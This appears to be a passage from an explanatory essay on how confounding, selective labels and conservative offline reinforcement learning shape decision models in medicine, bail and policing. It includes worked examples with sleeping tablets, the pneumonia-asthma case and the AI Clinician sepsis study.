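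This is confounding by indication again, and a bigger database would not remove it. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, 1,000 of the 2,000 who stopped would die, and the analyst would be more confident of the same wrong answer. Gutman and colleagues note that no test on the data can rule out a hidden cause of this kind. Even a few dying patients can distort the result. If only two of the 20 had stopped because they were dying, the expected death rate among those who stopped would still be 18%.

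Knowing the reasons would remove the confounding in this example, but the analyst would still have only ten people to estimate from, one of whom died. That is compatible with a true death rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Records can also make stopping look safer than it is. If the first ten had stopped because they had recovered, and none of them had died, the record would show one death in 20, and stopping would seem to halve the risk. A similar confusion once led a model to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Whether a record makes treatment or stopping look better than it is depends on who tends to stop. Trials that choose at random who stops avoid the problem.

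Life support is a real case in which the reason for stopping and the outcome are even harder to separate. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, the patient usually dies, and no one finds out whether he would have woken. Of the patients Elmer and colleagues studied, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital, and 340 had a clearly bad outcome, meaning brain death or discharge while still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or limited treatment, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The recovery rate is 26% if a researcher counts these 1,431 as patients who could not have recovered, and 65% if the researcher leaves them out.

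Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists from several countries to review the 1,431 cases and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. At least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases, but all of a case's reviewers did so in only 227. In 1,228 cases, every reviewer put it below 10%. Most of these patients probably had very poor prospects, but the usual assumption that none of them could have recovered is too strong. The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates, and no one can check whether those estimates were right.

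Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these estimates to help train prediction models. Their data covered 2,497 patients, including 1,429 whose outcomes no one could know. They warn that a model trained to count every such death as a failure to recover mostly learns to predict when doctors gave up. Testing only on patients with known outcomes does not solve this, because models that ranked those patients about equally well could give quite different chances of recovery to the others. Bringing a model closer to the specialists' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known cases.

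In the tablet example, deaths among people who stopped made stopping look dangerous, because the analyst compared them with people who continued. In intensive care, deaths after doctors withdraw support can make continuing look futile. This happens when an analyst predicts recovery from patients' condition on arrival without accounting for the withdrawal, and so attributes the deaths to that condition. Doctors who rely on the prediction may then withdraw support from the next patient in a similar condition too.

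### Bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Here, detaining the defendant counts as acting and releasing him counts as refraining. If the judge releases him, the court will find out whether he turns up for trial, and the police may find out whether he commits another crime. If the judge detains him, no one learns what he would have done if released. The record is therefore more informative about refraining than about acting, while in medicine the reverse is usually true.

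Lakkaraju and colleagues described this case of selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Judges do not release a random sample of defendants, so a model's performance on those released may not hold for the rest. The paper proposes a workaround called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so that both judges see similar people. Researchers know how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved. They remove from the count the ten whom an algorithm rates riskiest, as though the judge had detained them. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, so the researchers can compare the crimes committed by the two groups without guessing what any detained person would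 have done. However, the method never tests the release of the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used machine learning to predict what defendants in New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 would do if released. They compared decisions based on these predictions with the judges' decisions, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges among other methods. In one simulation, decisions based on the predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

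The 41.9% cut in detention comes from choosing better whom to detain, so it doesn't prove that judges detain too many people. The city could use the same improvement to reduce crime instead. A judge who detained the right number of people but picked many of the wrong ones would produce the same result. Showing that the number was too high would require weighing the harm of jail against the harm of the crimes it prevents, just as one weighs B against H to set a treatment threshold.

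The most serious objection is that judges see things the record lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 who came to the hearing with relatives, and six of them later miss their court date. She detains the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants puts the risk at 10% and predicts ten absences if the judge releases all 100, but there would be 22. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this kind of private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges have information the algorithm lacks, researchers can still calculate a range for the algorithm's performance on certain measures of error. To get a single figure,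 they have to assume strict overlap and that nothing outside the record affected both release and outcome.

Overlap does not always hold in bail data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail, so no judge releases anyone like them. It proposes using the experts' knowledge to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable where consistent decisions are correct, but it would also reproduce any mistake that every judge makes.

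In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. This suggests that private information did little to improve most judges' decisions, which considerably weakens the objection, at least for that court. The remaining judges may still know something useful.

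A better prediction may also fail to change what courts do. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge decides both whether to set bail and how much, so the choice is rarely just between jail and release. About a third of people in American pretrial detention are there because they cannot pay bail, according to Steging and Zbiegień. The judge may have meant to release them, so a researcher can't be sure whether to record the decision as acting or refraining.

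Steging and Zbiegień's own experiment, on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020, shows how much depends on what a developer does about the missing outcomes. Overall, about 3.8% of defendants failed to appear in court. Among those denied bail the figure was 0.01%, since a person in jail can hardly miss a hearing except by escaping or dying. The researchers tried five ways of handling the detained defendants:

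- keep the recorded label, "appeared";
- change every label to "failed to appear", on the theory that the judge was right to worry;
- drop these cases;
- drop them, but give extra weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants.

They trained three types of model on each version of the data. Changing the method altered the predictions more than changing the type of model did. The extra weighting, the standard statistical correction, gave almost the same results as dropping the cases. None of the models predicted well. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, they scored about 10 or 11 on defendants whose behaviour was known.

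The first two methods err in opposite directions. A model trained on the recorded labels learns that people like those judges detained reliably come to court, so it tends to favour releasing them. With the labels reversed, the model learns that such people abscond, so it favours detaining more of them. Steging and Zbiegień consider both methods questionable for prediction but suggest that they could serve as lower and upper bounds.

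### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In police data, the decision to patrol an area also helps create the record used to plan the next patrol. Police learn of some crimes when residents report them and of others only because an officer is there. In an area without patrols, a blank record could mean that no crime occurred or that no officer was there to see one.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and one officer goes to the area of that colour. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. Ensign and colleagues generously assumed that an officer finds crime at its true rate, and they defined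 success as sending each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, patrols should be split evenly, but the long-run split instead depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one of each, every split is equally likely.

The result is worse when the rates are unequal. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right share of patrols for B is 11/21, or about 52%. But the red balls multiply at a rate proportional to 10 and the black balls at a rate proportional to 11. However small the difference in rates, the faster-growing color eventually makes up nearly all the balls in the urn, so B's share of the patrols approaches 100%.

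Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records as the starting point and estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model sent it 100%. When they ran the same test with PredPol, a commercial program that police forces had used, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right share.

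Residents' reports help a lot because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper sends about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland area, which is only three percentage points too high. That calculation assumes residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which is unlikely.

The remedy is to discount discoveries from heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the police drop 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, A yields nine discoveries for every one in B, and after the discount the two contribute the same amount. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right shares. The discount works because the police know where they sent their officers. A hospital could apply a similar discount to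 diagnoses if it knew how likely each patient was to be tested, but doctors order tests partly for reasons they don't record.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the loop, in theory, to other institutions. A decision-maker publishes a model, people change their behaviour in response, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those the model accepts, as a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. In one example, when the decision-maker trains only on accepted cases, the model's score appears to improve the further its setting moves in one direction, so the decision-maker pushes the setting to the limit of the allowed range.

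### Which decision reveals the outcome

Medical testing resembles policing more than bail, because the outcome is learned by acting and stays unknown for patients who aren't tested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict heart attacks and related emergencies from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Only patients whom doctors test further have a reliable diagnosis to train on, and doctors choose them partly using information that is not in the tracing. Medical statisticians have studied this problem, called *verification bias*, since at least 1983.

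| Decision | What reveals the outcome | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for a heart attack | Testing (acting) | Whether untested patients had one |
| Patrolling an area | Patrolling (acting) | Unreported crime where no officer went |
| Life support after cardiac arrest | Continuing it (acting) | Who would have recovered after a withdrawal |
| Bail | Release (refraining) | What detained people would have done |

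Records therefore under-represent refraining in some institutions but not in others. They do so for tests and patrols, where a decision not to act leaves no result. They also do so for drugs that almost everyone continues. A hospital can record a death whether or not the patient stopped the drug, but few patients stop, and their reasons are often missing. Bail records instead under-represent acting. Intensive care does not fit the premise well either, because its records include many withdrawals of life support but don't show what further treatment would have achieved.

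A model trained on records that leave out what happens when nothing is done may err toward acting or toward not acting. For example, if a developer labels every untested patient as healthy, the model will learn to predict few heart attacks among the kinds of people doctors rarely test, and it will recommend too few tests for them.

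## Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

Even if a hospital treats too many patients and keeps incomplete records, a model trained on those records won't necessarily recommend too much treatment. That depends largely on whether the developer trains the model to copy decisions or to predict outcomes, and on how its output is turned into a recommendation.

Suppose 1,000 patients have indistinguishable records, and doctors treated 600 of them. An imitation model can't tell the 600 from the other 400, so it has to give everyone the same probability of treatment, q. Training finds the q that makes the recorded decisions most probable, which means maximising

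600 log q + 400 log(1 − q).

The maximum is at q = 0.6, so the model learns the hospital's treatment rate exactly. Its recommendations depend on how it uses that probability. If it recommends treatment at random 60% of the time, it will do so for about 600 of the next 1,000 such patients. If it always recommends the most frequent decision, it will recommend treatment for all 1,000. Under the same rule, it would recommend treatment for none of them if the doctors had treated only 400 of 1,000 patients.

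Now suppose that only 300 of the 1,000 patients benefit from treatment.

| Doctors treat | Doctors' error | Model that samples at random | Model that gives the most frequent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 too many | About 300 too many | 700 too many |
| 400 | 100 too many | About 100 too many | 300 too few |

Copying can therefore preserve, amplify or reverse a bias. The sampling model also does worse than it appears to in the table. Doctors may have picked out many of the right patients using signs missing from the record, while a model that treats 600 people at random will reach only about 180 of the 300 who benefit.

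Copying the doctors' decisions might have reversed the result in the New York tonsil examinations. The doctors recommended surgery for about 45% of the children in each round. If nothing in the children's files had predicted which ones the doctors would choose, a model that copied the more common decision would have recommended surgery for none of them.

### Following the majority on purpose

Real records distinguish between patients, so a model sorts patients into groups, and the same arithmetic applies within each group. Following the majority can then improve on individual doctors' decisions. If doctors choose correctly 60% of the time in every group and their errors are unrelated, the most frequent choice will nearly always be correct. It will be wrong, however, where most doctors share a mistaken habit.

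Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, recommend building treatment policies this way. They use decision trees to sort patients into groups through a series of simple questions, and choose the treatment that doctors most often gave each group. They argue that this standardises practice and draws on the expertise of many clinicians. The resulting policy also stays close enough to what doctors already do that researchers can estimate from old records how well it would work.

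Matsson and colleagues tested the majority policy on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis, with eight treatment options, including no drug. Disease activity averaged 11.1 under the doctors' own decisions and an estimated 9.3 under the policy, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate. In a second test, on 11,482 patients with sepsis, the policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its estimated value corresponds to a survival rate of about 87%, compared with 86% in practice, but the estimate varied so much between repeated splits of the data that the difference could easily be chance. The arthritis result is more convincing, though they acknowledge that unrecorded confounding could still distort it.

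The method also strongly tends to leave treatment unchanged. In one large group of arthritis patients, doctors changed the treatment less than 7% of the time, so a policy that follows the majority never changes it. This suits a lasting disease better than it suits the 82-year-old woman's ten medicines, as does the Parkinson's system's default of keeping current drugs. If doctors stop the sleeping tablet for one in ten patients like her, the majority policy never stops it. It also adds a drug only when most doctors would. Her list would therefore hardly change, and the model would turn her doctors' moderate status quo bias into a nearly absolute one.

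Matsson and colleagues built their model in two parts. One predicts whether the doctor will switch treatment and the other predicts the new treatment, so a developer can directly raise the probability of switching. When the researchers raised it, estimated disease activity fell for most versions of the policy, but the estimates became much less certain because few patients in the data had switched in those circumstances.

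### Systems that recommend orders

A developer can also set a model to recommend anything that has more than, say, a 25% chance of being the doctor's choice. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to imitate clinicians at 707,598 visits by people aged 65 or over. It predicted which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests and scans, the clinician would enter. Doctors ordered a cholesterol test at about 28% of visits. A model that could not tell patients apart would give each of them a 28% chance of getting the test, so with a 25% cut-off it would recommend the test at every visit.

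The network could tell patients apart to some extent, but doctors had placed only about 35% of the orders it recommended at this cut-off. Its probabilities were still accurate on average, typically within about 1.5 percentage points of how often doctors placed the orders.

Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders but did not know its source. The list came from the real clinician, the general model, or a version of that model that Streiffer and colleagues had trained further on the work of 25 clinicians whom peers had named as skilled diagnosticians.

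| Source of the list | Median number of orders | Median number the reviewer disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Real clinician | 4 | 0 |
| General model | 6 | 1 |
| Model trained further on recommended clinicians | 8 | 2 |

The imitation models recommended more orders than the clinicians they imitated, and reviewers thought some of the extra orders were wrong. Since the general model had learned the doctors' ordering rates fairly well, the excess may have come mostly from the step that turned probabilities into a list. Further training on admired clinicians didn't reduce the excess.

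This is good evidence that an order recommender can propose too much, but it does little to show whether the model learned overuse from the doctors. Streiffer and colleagues did not measure low-value care, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to a needless test that she would order herself. They do warn that imitating doctors may reproduce biases in clinical practice, but their examples are mostly of doctors doing too little, such as failing to recognise delirium, heart failure and depression in older people.

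*Deep into Laboratory* presents a recommender of laboratory tests, also trained on clinical practice data, as a remedy for both overuse and underuse. It suggests that hospitals elsewhere could adopt the system by adjusting its thresholds. A higher threshold would produce fewer tests, but if the model has learned how often doctors order each test, it would remove the ones they order least consistently. The system would then still recommend a useless test that everyone orders, and might drop a valuable one that only the better doctors order.

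### When good care makes a patient look safe

Training a model to predict outcomes avoids copying doctors' decisions directly, but those decisions still affect the outcomes. The best-known example is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, reducing admissions and saving money. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

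The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the model would have sent some patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher.

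A prediction of this kind averages over the care that patients received. If x is the patient's condition and c is the care, the model estimates

P(death | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(death | x, c),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma and pneumonia die in intensive care and 30% would die at home. If the hospital sends all of them to intensive care, the model correctly predicts 5%. Once the hospital uses that prediction to send them home, P(c | x) changes and the true figure becomes 30%.

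The researchers on the original project had neural networks that were more accurate than their simpler models, but they decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. Like the earlier models, it rated patients with asthma as safer, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural networks had probably learned the same pattern for chest pain, but the rule-based model that exposed the asthma problem had no rule about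 chest pain. An expert can delete the asthma effect from the transparent model or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

The transparent model also learned from tests that doctors had not ordered. It predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A missing result is useful for prediction as long as doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would predict a lower risk for the untested patients even if they were sick.

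In the asthma case, a model trained on records of vigorous treatment learned to advise less treatment. The opposite can happen when the treatment does harm. If sleeping tablets cause falls, a model will correctly predict that patients who take them are likely to fall. A ward that responds to high predicted risk by treating more might then give the 82-year-old woman a drug for her dizziness and keep her on the sleeping tablet. Whether an outcome model errs toward acting or refraining depends partly on whether the recorded care helped.

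### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that poorly measured health data can lead algorithms to reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Their later study of emergency doctors, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), shows how much work it takes to avoid this. It examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital, where doctors decided whether to test patients for a blocked coronary artery, using either a stress test or a catheter threaded into the heart. Doctors tested patients at 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tested later received a stent or bypass surgery.

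Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to such treatment, using up to 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. Among tested patients kept out of the training data, about 1% of tests in the lowest-risk tenth led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 for each year of life gained, which looked like reasonable value. But the cost was $1,352,466 for the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, and 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life, a common limit for what is worth paying.

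This over-testing was fairly easy to find because tested patients have test results. The model's predictions were unreliable for untested patients, who have no results. Taken at face value, those predictions implied 2,738 positive results among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, about ten times the number doctors had found. But doctors had information that the model lacked, and when Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiogram tracings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients. A hospital that followed the original model would have tested far too many people, even though the model was not trained to copy doctors' decisions.

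Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, not to fill in the missing test results. They then checked what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. A missed blockage tends to lead to a late diagnosis of heart damage, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Among all untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% did, and 3.3% died.

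The doctors might have known that these patients were at risk but judged them too frail for treatment. However, a doctor who suspects a heart problem will at least order an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and painless. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked separately at untested patients who had not had an electrocardiogram either. In the highest-risk quarter of this group, 4.3% had an event, which suggests that doctors had overlooked the danger.

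The strongest evidence comes from the timing of visits. Some triage shifts sent more patients for testing than others, though similar patients arrived on each. On average, patients who came during high-testing shifts were not clearly healthier over the following year. But among patients with the highest predicted risk, those who came during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within the year than those who came during the lowest-testing shifts. Extra testing therefore helped the patients the model had identified. The comparison can't show whether testing would help patients no shift would have tested.

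The amount of under-testing is much less certain than its existence. Depending on the assumptions, estimates of the missing tests range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number doctors performed. A cautious simulation of better testing reduced the total number of tests by 47%, with 29% of the remaining tests going to patients whom doctors had not been testing. Insurance data on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older, also showed both over-testing and under-testing.

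Simply testing less would have corrected only one of these errors. On the lowest-testing shifts, 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients were tested, compared with 3.0% on the highest-testing shifts. But only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients were tested on those low-testing shifts, compared with 32.3% on the highest-testing ones.

The study also shows that the two ways of training can produce different models from the same hospital's data. Among a series of risk models, the one that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the symptom most people associate with a heart attack. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. A model trained to copy these doctors would probably learn the same bias, which training on test results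 might correct.

### Scoring models by agreement

A developer who tests a model by how often it agrees with past doctors would probably not notice that correction. Suppose the treatment helps none of the 1,000 patients in the example, of whom doctors treated 600. The best model treats no one, but it agrees with the doctors in only 40% of cases. The model that samples at random agrees in 52% of cases on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the one that treats everyone agrees in 60%. A developer who chose the model with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that over-treats most.

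*ClinicNet* describes a system that uses similar past cases to predict what hospital clinicians will order, and reports that its lists are more accurate than checklists written by human committees. If accuracy means matching what clinicians ordered, a committee that deliberately left out a popular but useless test would score lower. Streiffer and colleagues are more careful, and say they do not take high predictive performance as evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

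Judging a model by patients' outcomes is better, but it becomes unreliable when the model departs far from past practice. Matsson and colleagues estimated the value of each policy by giving every past patient a weight, w. This is the probability of the patient's actual treatments under the new policy, divided by their probability under the doctors' practice. A patient whose treatment closely fits the new policy but was unusual for the doctors gets a very large weight. The number of patients who effectively contribute to the estimate is

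(Σw)² / Σw².

Four patients with equal weights count as four. If one has a weight of 97 and the other three each have a weight of 1, together they count as about 1.06.

For sepsis, the majority policy's estimate was based on the equivalent of 64 patients, out of 2,297 in the test data. Estimates for policies from reward-maximising methods were based on the equivalent of fewer than 20. As a check, Matsson and colleagues also included a policy that picked treatments at random. It received the highest score, implying that about 99% of patients would survive, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of 1.6 patients.

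Developers have a good reason to prefer policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because they can evaluate only those. But this preference makes them less likely to choose a policy that would correct a habit nearly all doctors share.

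## What "conservative" means in offline reinforcement learning

Conservative methods train a model to prefer familiar decisions by penalising those that are rare in the data. Where doctors nearly always give a drug, withholding it is the rare decision, so the model will tend to recommend the drug. This might surprise a hospital manager who expected a conservative model to recommend treatment for fewer patients.

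According to the fourth premise, conservative learning is one of the safeguards that fail to remove a bias toward acting. It was designed to solve a different problem, which is that without a safeguard like this, a model that learns from a fixed set of records tends to recommend treatments that hardly anyone has tried.

### Why plain Q-learning overrates rare decisions

From the states, decisions and rewards in the records, many of these methods estimate a *value function*, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect if a patient in state s receives decision a now and the model's policy makes every later decision. The model then recommends the decision with the highest Q. In *Q-learning*, which Levine and colleagues describe, the estimates should satisfy

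Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the states that may come next. Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over the decisions a′ available in the next state. If a ward reviews a patient's tablets every week, the value of stopping one today is this week's reward plus the discounted value of the best decision next week. The algorithm starts from rough guesses and repeats the calculation until the two sides roughly agree.

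Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to give a value that is too high. Suppose a doctor can choose among 25 equally good treatments, each with a true value of 0.50, and the estimates are typically off by 0.10 in either direction. The model uses only the highest of the 25 estimates, which will be about 0.70 on average. Estimates are least reliable for decisions with few patients behind them, so the highest one often belongs to a rare decision. The inflated value then enters the calculation for the previous week, and the error carries into the week before that.

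In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model would eventually try the overrated decision, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A model trained only on old records can't do this, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

### Three doses

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients like the 82-year-old woman, all of whom were taking a sleeping tablet when they arrived. Doctors kept 900 on the full dose, halved the dose for 95 and stopped the drug for five. The reward is the share of the next three months that a patient spends at home. There is only one decision, so the estimated value of each option is the average reward of the patients who received it.

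A simple conservative rule subtracts a penalty from each estimate and picks the option with the highest

estimated value − c / √n,

where n is the number of patients who received that option and c sets how cautious the rule is. The square root comes from statistics. Kumar and colleagues' analysis uses an error bound of the same form, in which the likely error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

| Option | Patients | Estimated value (c = 0) | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 1 |
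|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 900 | 0.70 | 0.683 | **0.667** |
| Half dose | 95 | 0.74 | **0.689** | 0.637 |
| No drug | 5 | **0.78** | 0.556 | 0.333 |

With no penalty, the rule stops the drug. With c = 0.5 it halves the dose, and with c = 1 it keeps everyone on the full dose, which has the lowest average of the three. A developer who raised c for safety would have made the rule more cautious about the data, but also made it favor heavier treatment.

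The developer has a good defence, because five cases are poor grounds for withdrawing a drug and changing the treatment of 900 people. If the share of time patients spend at home has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average for five patients has a standard error of about 0.11, which is more than the gap between 0.78 and 0.70. If one of the five had died on the first day instead of doing about as well as the others, the average would have been 0.62, the worst of the three. The five may also have been unusually fit.

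However, limited evidence for stopping is not evidence for continuing. The conservative rule puts the burden of proof on whichever option is rarer, which in this hospital is stopping, whereas a drug regulator puts it on the drug. The rule also has to choose an option, so it recommends the full dose where a careful statistician might say that the data are insufficient to decide.

The same rule can favour too little treatment. If the counts were swapped, so that 900 patients took no drug and averaged 0.70 while five took the full dose and averaged 0.78, the rule with c = 1 would recommend no drug. A conservative model trained on records from a ward that neglects pain, for example, would tend to recommend too little pain relief.

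The penalty shrinks as records accumulate. If the hospital collected about 75,000 records in the original proportions and the averages stayed the same, stopping the drug would score highest even with c = 1. A model that copied the majority would still recommend the full dose.

### The Conservative Q-Learning loss

Kumar and colleagues build the caution into training. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts Q to reduce a single error term, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a penalty to it. The method minimises

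α (E_μ[Q] − E_β[Q]) + ½ E[(Q − y)²],

where each E is an average over the recorded states. The parts work as follows:

- **½ E[(Q − y)²]** is the ordinary Q-learning error. The target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so this term keeps Q consistent with what happened to patients.
- **E_μ[Q]** is the average value of decisions drawn from a distribution μ, which leans toward decisions that currently look good. Minimising this term pushes their values down.
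- **E_β[Q]** is the average value of the decisions doctors took. The minus sign means that minimising the loss pushes these values up.
- **α** sets the strength of the penalty.

The full method also includes a term that shapes μ, for example by keeping it from putting all its weight on one decision.

A decision that doctors often take gets pushed in both directions, and the effects largely cancel. A decision that looks good but is rare mostly gets pushed down. In a problem with a single decision, the loss is lowest when

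Q = y − α (μ/β − 1),

where μ and β now stand for the probabilities that the two distributions give to that decision.

In the sleeping-tablet example, β is 0.9 for the full dose, 0.095 for half and 0.005 for none. If μ gives each option a probability of one third, the penalty raises the value of the full dose by 0.63α, lowers that of the half dose by 2.5α and lowers that of no drug by 66α. With α = 0.01, the three values become 0.71, 0.71 and 0.12, with the half dose slightly ahead. With α = 0.02, the full dose has the highest value. The progression is the same as before, but here the penalty depends on the share of patients who received each option. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would leave the penalty unchanged unless the developer lowered α. Kumar and colleagues note that a smaller α is enough when there is more data.

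Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the penalty will with high probability keep the estimated value of the model's policy from exceeding its true value. A developer can therefore expect the policy to do at least as well as estimated. It may still not be the best policy available, and the proof assumes that the recorded states contain everything relevant to the outcome. In tests on simulated control tasks, CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several datasets collected from people, it was the only method tested that beat simple copying, so a conservative method can improve on the behaviour policy.

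Other methods fall back on the behaviour policy directly. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), a method from 2019, sets a minimum number of cases for each decision. The model takes any decision with fewer cases exactly as often as the doctors did, and chooses freely only among the others. With a minimum of 20 cases in the example, it would stop the drug for 0.5% of patients, as the doctors did, and give the other 99.5% the half dose.

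Specialists know that the penalty can be too strong. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a method that learns from several recorded steps at a time. It reduces excessive pessimism while performing at least as well as the behaviour policy, partly by moving its estimates closer to that policy's value. Performing at least as well as the hospital's own doctors is a low standard if the hospital over-treats.

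### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with intravenous fluids and with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The best doses remain uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a model to choose doses. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states, and gave the model 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose to choose from. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

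The "AI Clinician" was developed on 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested on records of 79,073 more from other hospitals. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, but would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, up from 17% under the doctors.

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues scored a policy of giving neither drug to anyone. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They found it hard to believe that leaving septic patients untreated was better on average.

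Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system from its published description, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The estimated value of their best policy implied that mortality would fall from about 40% to 30%. Yet when one patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, their model advised no treatment. They blamed the way policies earn rewards from the records. Because doctors give the sickest patients the most treatment, a model can learn to associate treatment with death. A policy can also score well by differing from the doctors in hard cases, because the evaluation then gives those cases almost no weight.

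Several months before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) described similar failures in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among them, so the paper is a warning about the whole approach rather than an attack on that system. When they applied a standard algorithm to data from 19,275 patients with sepsis, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the algorithm had no record of what happened to very sick patients whom doctors left alone, it rated that untried option above treatments with known poor results.

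Conservative methods aim to prevent this overrating of rare decisions. Here the records came from doctors who treated aggressively, but the model learned to do too little, which counts against the argument that models inherit a bias toward acting.

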